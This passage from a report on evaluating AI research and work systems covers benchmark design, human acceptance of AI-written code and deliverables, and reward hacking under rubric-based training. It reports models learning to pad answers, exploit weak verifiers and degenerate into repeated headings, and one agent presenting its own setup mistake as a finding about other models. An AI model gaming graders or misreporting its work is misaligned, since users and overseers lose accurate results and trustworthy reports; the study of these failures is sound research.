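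*SearchSwarm* (2026) reports transfer in the other direction. Its system trained only on questions with short answers, and the paper says its ability generalizes to the same four long-answer benchmarks. But during training the main agent had to write a full explanation with citations for each answer, and its helper agents had to send it detailed reports, so the system was practising report writing too. This fits the DR Tulu experiment, where what the examples had the model write mattered a great deal.

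### Do the same models do well at both?

A buyer comparing finished systems also needs to know whether those with high short-answer scores tend to write better reports. Nobody seems to have published a study that correlates the two across many models. The closest substitute is *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analyses scores on twelve benchmarks from the public Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 2026. The benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam and four that imitate paid work or the use of tools over many steps. Of those four, GDPval is the most similar to report writing.

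Among the 96 model configurations scored on every benchmark, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, and the work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, across ten benchmarks and 156 models, but its data came from the same organization as Zhu's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

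General ability could produce correlations this high without any special link between short answers and reports. If two scores have nothing in common apart from general ability, then

correlation(short answers, reports) = correlation(short answers, ability) × correlation(reports, ability)

If short-answer and report scores each have a correlation of 0.89 with general ability, and nothing else links them, they will have a correlation of 0.79 with each other, the same as the average on the leaderboard. Training a model to find short answers could then leave its reports unchanged. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but learning new words doesn't make a child taller.

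Age matters for models too. A model's release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor, and after Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the correlation therefore exists because newer models are better at most things. The correlation would help a buyer choose between a model from 2024 and one from 2026, but it would be less useful for comparing two released in the same month.

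General ability also doesn't fully explain benchmark scores. Zhu tried to predict each work benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks, once with a single factor and once with three. With the statistical methods that predicted best, using three factors reduced the error by only 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. With another family of methods, three factors did worse than one. The three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better, so the extra information isn't specific to work. The predictors included the other work benchmarks, so the test was easier than predicting real work from exam questions alone.

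A direct test would need short-answer and report scores for the same few dozen models. Researchers could estimate each model's general ability from other benchmarks, remove its effect from both scores, and check whether the adjusted scores are still correlated. If they aren't, short-answer scores add nothing to a general ranking of models for someone choosing a model to write reports.

### Working backwards from the answer

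The makers of checkable research tasks often start with an answer and then write a question to fit it. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that are hard to answer but have short answers that are easy to verify. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research system couldn't solve them. BrowseComp's makers acknowledged that it doesn't test writing long answers or resolving ambiguity, which are both challenges of real requests. They compared it to programming competitions, which are an incomplete but useful test of a programmer.

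Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) keep more of the research process in their tasks. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, they divide deep research into finding the claims that answer a request and writing them up, and argue that finding the claims is what defines it. Their benchmark, LiveDRBench, therefore grades a structured list of findings and ignores the prose. One of its 100 tasks is to list all the non-anime animated films with a critics' rating of at least 95% and a running time of 80 to 85 minutes. Another is to identify a flight that made an unusual number of failed landing attempts and give the time and runway of each.

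A finding gets no credit if it is wrong or if all its supporting details are wrong, so a lucky guess at the flight wouldn't count. The score is an F1, so a list of films loses marks for missing films as well as for wrong ones. In 2025, OpenAI's deep research system did best, with an average F1 of 0.55. Across systems, scores for single categories of task ranged from 0.02 to 0.72.

Tasks with checkable answers now commonly ask for a complete list or table. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 tasks for DeepSearchQA in which a system has to merge scattered information into an exhaustive list. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* describes a version of the WideSearch benchmark that counts a task as solved only if every cell of a table matches the key. That standard is hard to meet on large tables. A system that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would fill in a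 100-cell table correctly only 37% of the time.

Perplexity's *WANDR* has no stored table of answers. For each record, the system must submit an item, an answer, a web address and the passages that support the answer. The verifier then fetches the page again and removes duplicates, and a model judge checks whether the passages appear on the page and meet every requirement. One task is to find at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. Each company needs a page about the appointment and another about its stock exchange listing, so the task requires 140 records. The median task requires 245.

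Perplexity tested six systems and its own did best, according to an article republished by gmagazine. Its system scored 0.363 when partly complete records of companies or people earned partial credit, and 0.133 when the records had to be complete. It missed a substantive requirement on 41.4% of the pages it submitted, and 57.5% of its excerpts didn't support the full claim. It would have scored 0.531 if the test had checked only retrieval.

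WANDR has no list of all the right answers, so it measures recall against the number of records requested. A system that finds 70 small companies gets the same credit as one that finds the 70 largest. Checking each record against its source removes the need to build an answer key, but without a complete key the verifier can't detect when an important appointment is missing.

### Letting the sources determine the questions

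Writing hundreds of these tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so some teams have a model write them from a collection of documents. In *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, late 2026), a deep research agent explores a collection from a starting point, such as a company name, and uses what it finds to write a question and a verifier for the answers. The team used as few as 100 starting points per collection and built environments for general web search, company filings and scientific literature.

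The system being trained also searches a stored copy of relevant web pages instead of the live web, which cut the cost of searching by a factor of 260. The resulting model has only four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and averaged 49.3% on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent. Adding training on science and finance improved scores outside those subjects too. This is good evidence that skill at checkable research carries over between subjects, but weaker evidence about open-ended reports, because the verifier can reward only what an agent wrote it to check.

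Zhu and colleagues use a similar method but end with a report. A model starts with a broad topic, splits it into narrower questions, and splits those again, keeping a question only if documents in the collection can help answer it. This typically produces about 55 questions. The model then selects about five of the most specific questions, writes a request that covers them, and turns them into about seven weighted criteria. About 58% of the criteria are factual, and the rest concern comparison or reasoning. A second model checks whether the request and the criteria match.

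The criteria are fairly good at catching factual errors. The team changed three to five facts, such as a name or a date, in each of 750 reports. Rubrics from the trees scored the original higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs. Rubrics that a model wrote from the request, with the help of a search, did so in 86.8%. The team didn't alter the reasoning in the reports, so the test doesn't show how well the other 42% of the criteria work.

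Training on the tree rubrics also led to better reports. With the same requests and amount of training, the model averaged 67.1 on three long-answer benchmarks, compared with 63.3 with rubrics based on a search and 64.8 with rubrics a model wrote from the request alone. Some of this advantage is built in, because the requests, unlike a retailer's, came from the trees, so the tree rubrics were bound to fit them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requests made from Wikipedia and scientific papers may not resemble what users want, especially when private data or rapidly changing facts are involved.

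### Converting the market report

A benchmark maker could convert the request about Japan's elderly consumers into a set of cells to fill in. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) has three kinds of cell that would be useful: an exact value, a range with the method for deriving it, and "not available".

| Part of the request | Checkable version | How to check it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many elderly people there will be | The official projection for each decade to 2050 | Compare with the key | Whether to trust the official projection |
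| What they might spend | Transport spending in 2040 if spending per person grows by 1% a year | Redo the calculation | The choice of growth rate |
| How their habits may change | Twenty published findings on changes since 2020, each with a quoted passage | Fetch the pages again | Which changes matter to a retailer |
| What no source reveals | Transport spending by people over 85 in one small town | The key is "not available" | Little, if the key is right |
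| What the retailer should do | None | None | The whole recommendation |

The converted task keeps the population figures almost unchanged. It also still tests part of an analyst's honesty, because a system that invents a figure for the small town will lose a mark. The task takes much less work to grade, and if the retailer disputes a cell, anyone can settle it by checking the source.

The spending forecast changes more. At 1% growth a year, spending per person rises by 22% over 20 years, and at 2% it rises by 49%. If the request names the rate, every competent system gets the same total, but the cell tests only whether the system can find the starting figures and multiply. If the request doesn't name the rate, the key needs a range that includes both totals. An analyst who studied pensions and settled on 1.5% would get the same mark as a system that picked 1.5% at random. *DeepWeb-Bench*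 stores a derivation with each such answer, which helps a grader follow the calculation but doesn't settle which growth rate is reasonable.

Wu and colleagues compared two reports, one built on demand scenarios and the other on customer groups. The two could have matching values in every cell, in which case the test would not capture the retailer's reason for preferring one of them.

### Research skill or retrieval skill?

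Supporters of checkable tasks can argue that a report is only as good as its findings, and that systems still fail at finding things. If the best system on WANDR can't assemble 70 appointments with proper evidence, nobody should expect its survey of a retailer's competitors to be complete. A model judge that reads only the survey might not notice what is missing. Record-by-record results also show a developer what to fix, such as excerpts that don't support the claim, whereas a low mark for "insight" gives little guidance.

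Supporters of checkable tasks can add that research involves judgment long before the writing starts. To list every film that meets five conditions, a system has to choose searches, resolve conflicting sources and decide when to stop. Java and colleagues set the threshold for deep research at ten minutes of work for an ideal human expert, and they exclude requests that a single web page already answers. Someone else can grade the writing, so evaluating the findings separately doesn't have to mean ignoring the prose.

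Java and colleagues' two stages leave no clear place for deciding which findings matter. Their introductory examples of deep research include policy proposals and academic surveys, but the tasks in LiveDRBench concern films, flights, materials, datasets and earlier papers, where there is a definite list of findings. A policy proposal has no such list, because choosing what to include is part of the proposal. *WideSearch* (2025) states that its large tables are difficult because of the scale of the work rather than the thinking required.

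Some results suggest that systems can handle evidence well but do less well on depth. Zhu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model that scored 86.0 on ScholarQA, ahead of OpenAI's deep research system at 79.6. On DeepResearch Bench, their model trailed OpenAI's system by 41.8 to 45.2 on depth and 41.7 to 46.8 on comprehensiveness. The training may have taught the model to find and cite evidence but not to interpret it. This is only suggestive, though, because the model is also much smaller and a model judge awarded the depth scores.

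The amount of searching doesn't explain much about report quality either. In RubricAtlas, Claude made 53 searches and read 50 pages per report, while Gemini made 13 searches and read five. When Wang and colleagues compared reports on the same task, the correlation between searching and completeness was at most 0.26, so searching accounted for at most about 7% of the variation. This suggests that developers shouldn't expect much better reports just from training a system to search for longer. Finding the right evidence could still be important, because a system can search often and find little.

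For the retailer, failing a checkable test is therefore more informative than passing one. A system that can't fill in the population and spending cells shouldn't write the market report. If several systems can fill them in, the retailer still has to compare their reports, because correct cells don't show which system would choose a sensible growth rate or identify what matters to a shop.

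## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness in real work?

A benchmark score is useful to a retailer who orders a market report only if it predicts whether they can act on the report. Software is a good place to test such predictions because programming tasks often come with automatic tests. Researchers can compare the test results with the decisions of people who would have to use the code.

Many large programs are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews each proposal and decides whether to merge it into the official version. Coding benchmarks usually skip this review and count a change as correct if the program then passes a set of tests, typically the ones that came with the original human solution.

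### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) is an early comparison of two standards for AI-written code: whether it passes tests and whether it is ready to merge. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, took 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

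All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of the four, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. This estimate is rough and covers only four changes. Both projects also have strict standards, and a small company might have accepted more.

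In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and METR concludes that they would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

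Both figures include an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks:

adjusted acceptance = share of changes accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap would be 35 points.

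Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A standard calculation puts the true figure between about 55% and 81%, and that range alone would allow a gap of 17 to 29 points. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but how much stricter is less certain.

METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, so it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Many complaints concerned style or the project's conventions, which another round might have fixed. But the maintainers also rejected some test-passing changes for not solving the original problem or for breaking other code, faults that tests are supposed to catch.

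The gap may have narrowed since then. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than either. METR did find weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but these signs largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

### Tests that fail good work

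Tests that are too strict can also make a benchmark understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five per task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

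Some of the tests require a detail that isn't in the instructions. For example, if a test checks for a function with a specific name, a working change that uses another name fails. In other tasks, the instructions leave out a requirement or suggest the wrong behaviour.

But some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete change can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails fewer than 20%. If 34% are broken, as the engineers judged, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 14% of the benchmark. It passes them either because the tests are lax or because it guessed an unstated requirement. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower its score.

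Overly strict tests explain little of the 24-point gap in METR's study. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. If that rate holds for the rest, correcting for it would narrow the gap by about two points.

### Would the gap be wider for reports?

The closest substitutes for a test suite in a market report are a rubric and a citation check, but neither tries the report out the way a test runs a program. A test will usually catch a function that returns the wrong number, whereas a rubric criterion for a spending forecast may only require that the report include one. Faulty code also often crashes, which exposes the fault, but a retailer whose Japanese shop does badly may never find out whether the forecast, the location or the weather was to blame.

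There are also reasons to expect a narrower gap for reports. Many of the flaws that maintainers object to matter because hundreds of other people will have to work with the code. A report stands alone, so a client can put up with untidy formatting if the analysis is sound. A rubric can also assess clarity and reasoning, which a software test can't, so its scores may be closer to the client's opinion.

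METR's design would work for reports. Experts would write some of the reports as a baseline, and AI systems would write the rest. People who had commissioned reports would decide which ones they would accept as paid work, without knowing who wrote them. Researchers would compare the acceptance rate with rubric scores for the same reports, then let the AI systems revise after comments and measure the gap again.

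Epoch AI, a research organization, tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a colleague had submitted it.

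GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. This kind of error could ruin a market report, but it would pass a criterion that only required a report to state its key findings.

A system can score 65% and still have none of its reports accepted, because a client needs everything important to be right at once. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements and the chances of meeting each are independent. A system that meets each requirement 65% of the time will meet all ten in about 1% of its reports. At 95%, that rises to about 60%. Usefulness can therefore stay near zero while scores climb, then rise quickly.

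Epoch's result probably looks a little worse than it should. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. People's first drafts often need revision too, as METR's 68% baseline suggests. Still, newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

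### Right answer, missing deadline

A correct answer to a tax question can still let a client down. *DAYJOB* (2026) contains 50 tax assignments from Surge AI, a company that sells expert work for training AI. In one, a client named Anna plans to sell her condo and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. She can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if she has lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. She moved out in August 2024, so either date qualifies.

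An AI agent answered Anna's question correctly but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. In five attempts, OpenAI's Astra never identified this deadline, while Anthropic's Opus identified it every time. An answer key would contain "either date", so all of Astra's answers would match it.

Leaving out the warning about the deadline does no harm if Anna's sale goes through on time. At a tax rate of 15%, losing the whole exclusion would cost her $37,500. If there is a 2% chance that the sale misses the deadline, the omission costs her $750 on average. No grader can work out that figure from the document alone, because it depends on the housing market and on what Anna does next. A tax adviser would still mention the deadline, since it takes only one sentence.

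Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of an assignment's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages are consistent with five attempts at each assignment, or 250 per model. If so, the three models passed 27, 24 and 23 times, and such small differences are little evidence that one model is better than another. The pass rates are low partly because of the threshold, since an attempt that meets 90% of the criteria fails, just like one that meets none.

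### Professionals judging finished work

Two larger benchmarks cover many occupations and have people compare an AI system's finished work with a professional's.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, presents 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public set of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the models' deliverables with the expert's without knowing which was which, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables judged at least as good as the expert's. In later results, the top model reached about 74%.

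Two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as the experts who compare research reports. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with a professional 66% of the time. That rate is less impressive than it looks, because the measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automatic grader also did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, so Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

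A deliverable that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and only about 3% were "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new grader preferred GPT-5's version. A GDPval score can therefore understate how much of a model's work is usable, while a software test score can overstate it.

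*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding standard. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done them for clients. The work includes architecture, game development and data analysis, and took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as the commissioned work, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The team first tried detailed rubrics but found that a deliverable could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

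In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The evaluators in the original study agreed more than 94% of the time, but nearly every deliverable was a failure. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time, so the figure is little evidence of how well people agree on which work is good enough. Such agreement matters much more now that a model succeeds on two projects in five, a rate at which random verdicts would agree only about half the time.

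| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What graders decide | Which deliverable is better | Whether a client would accept the work |
| Best result in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later result | About 74% | 41.3% |

In both benchmarks, human graders compare a model's output on real work with a professional's deliverable, yet the 2025 results were 45 points apart. Longer projects leave more room for a fatal mistake, and many of the freelance projects need drawings, video or other formats that models handled badly at the time. The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval with a model judge,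 even though Fable scores about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index.

Neither benchmark closely matches the report on Japan's elderly consumers. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately looked beyond software, research and writing, where models were already relatively strong, so the rise to 41.3% may come more from better design work than from better analysis. GDPval has more office work like the retailer's, but its instructions give the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The retailer's request would probably resemble the shortened instructions.

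### Time saved after checking

A usable report may still save no time if checking it takes too long. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect for a professional who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × time by hand

Here w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the expert's. On the 220 public tasks, doing the job by hand takes 404 minutes on average, and checking the model's work takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes per task and beats the expert on 39% of tasks (w = 0.39). If the expert redoes the other 61% by hand, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

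| Model | Share of tasks won | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

The professional would have finished sooner without GPT-4o. A model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of the time. At a 74% win rate, it would make the professional 1.85 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make them only 3.6 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes checking its work. Beyond a certain point, making the work quicker to check would help more than improving its quality.

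The estimate is pessimistic in one way, because a professional would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it is optimistic in assuming that checking always reveals whether the work is good enough, since two professionals often disagree about that, and in leaving out the harm done by disastrous mistakes that get through.

METR measured time directly in a randomized trial, which also supplied the 18 tasks in its August 2025 study. Experienced open-source developers took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Test scores alone didn't predict this slowdown, which surprised METR and other experts partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR later estimated that the agent's changes, including those that failed the tests, needed 42 minutes of repair on average, compared with 78 minutes to do the job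 from scratch. A developer who spent more than 36 minutes instructing the agent and finding out what was wrong would have lost time, which may explain part of the slowdown. The models in the trial are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

### Better decisions and later errors

A similar trial for reports could randomly assign each request to an analyst working alone or to one using a deep research system. Researchers would record the total time spent on each report, including time spent on the client's follow-up questions. They would also record what the client decided and which errors were found later.

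Such a trial would show how the reader behaves, which nobody can grade from the document. The retailer may never reach the right warning if it is on page 30. A polished report may persuade them to skip checks they would have made on a rough one. An excellent report may change nothing because the retailer had already decided to open the shop, while a mediocre one could save them millions by mentioning a planned change to pensions.

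Researchers would need to audit a random sample of reports from both groups equally thoroughly. Counting only the errors that clients find would be misleading, because clients who trust a report check it less closely. The audit would need to take place some months after delivery, when some forecasts would have come due and the auditors could see which mistakes had affected a decision.

Decisions are harder to study because luck strongly affects how they turn out. Suppose 60% of decisions turn out well with ordinary reports and 65% with AI help. Researchers would need nearly 1,500 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A retailer opens a few shops a year and may wait several years to learn whether each was a good idea. Time is much easier to measure, and a company that orders a few dozen reports a year could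 start by logging the hours its staff spend checking and correcting them.

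## What happens when models are trained on imperfect grades?

A model judge can grade a thousand reports for a few hundred dollars, and a developer can also use the grades to train the system that writes the reports. Each report's reward is then its rubric score, usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

Many experiments of this kind use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same request, the judge grades them all, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

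advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats this over thousands of requests.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes eight equally good reports on Japan's elderly consumers, each worth 0.50. One begins by stating that it rests on carefully examined assumptions, without saying what they are, and the judge gives it 0.51 and the others 0.50. The extra 0.01 wouldn't matter in a one-off test, but in training it gives that report an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Overrating the report by 0.20 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores removes the size of the difference. The model becomes slightly more likely to write such a sentence next time.

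Random mistakes by the judge would mostly cancel out over many requests. But if the judge overrates the same sentence every time, training keeps rewarding the model for writing it, so the mistake becomes more common as training goes on. Raising the training score without raising the quality it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. It can happen without the model intending it or having any information about the grader.

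### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models learn to exploit an imperfect grader. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions in medicine and science. In some runs the training verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

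Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to mark as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| | Weak verifier, medicine | Weak verifier, science | Strong verifier, medicine | Strong verifier, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
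| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged about two thirds of the model's new credit to be undeserved. In larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

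This would have been hard to predict from testing the two verifiers against human experts' verdicts. On that test, the weak verifier had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points below the strong one. The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may have been correct.

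Training with the weak verifier still improved the model. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The main problem with the weak verifier was that the scores it gave kept rising until the end of training, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to stop earlier.

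Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%). One criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepted several examples without checking for the explanations.
- Treating something implied as if it were stated (35%). In one case, the answer made a recommendation but left out the required explanation of why it was necessary.
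- Imprecise matching (29%). The verifier accepted a related idea in place of the one the criterion named. In a report on Japan, the number of elderly households might pass for the number of elderly people.

The grading instructions required the verifier to fail any criterion with a missing part, yet the most common type of mistake was giving credit when a part was missing. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions are approximate because language models diagnosed and sorted the mistakes.

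### When the rubric is the problem

A better verifier can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare answers to 500 medical questions from the original model and from the model trained using the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

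The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list of symptoms, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalize errors or require the answer to avoid something. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

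Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria tended to have more errors, but nearly the same proportion of their claims were wrong. The number of errors still matters, because a patient or a retailer might act on any one of them.

The judges' instructions may exaggerate the trained model's losses. When judging without the rubric, they were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, and a reader who wanted full coverage might have chosen the longer one. But model judges often favour longer texts, so their preference for the shorter answers is notable, and a drop in factual correctness doesn't depend on the reader's taste.

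Better verification reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 was the only judge, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The model answered single questions without a search engine, and each setting had only one training run. A research report has more room for padding, but a deep research system can look up a claim before making it, so the balance between completeness and accuracy could differ.

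### Making rubrics harder to game

One response is to keep changing the rubric. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, their deep research model, with what they call evolving rubrics:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each request, and a language model writes a first set of criteria based on the results. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. During training, DR Tulu makes several attempts at the request, each with its own searches.
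3. The rubric writer reads all the attempts, their search results and the existing criteria. It adds positive criteria for useful findings that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.
4. A model judge grades every attempt, and the grades become rewards.
5. The system discards any added criterion on which all the attempts scored the same. It ranks the others by how much the scores vary and keeps only the highest.

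The rubric writer has an advantage over each attempt because it can draw on all of them. If one attempt at the report on Japan mentions a planned change to pensions, the writer can require it in the rubric, and attempts that omit it will score lower.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but changing the grading criteria during training accounts for little of this gain. When the team kept only the initial criteria, the average on three of the benchmarks was at most two points lower, although the gap was growing. A shorter experiment with fixed rubrics started from an average of 54.7. Training with criteria based on a web search raised the average to 56.7, criteria written without a search raised it to 55.6, and one general rubric for every request left it at 54.8. None of these comparisons measures reward hacking directly.

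Another approach, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step and grades all attempts at a request on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time. An answer that is better in many ways still scores well whichever criteria remain.

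Researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, check the results on separate benchmarks every 20 training steps. Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together at first. Then the stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's kept climbing. On science questions, the largest model peaked at 67.5% and ended near 46%. By then, all its answers were hitting the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

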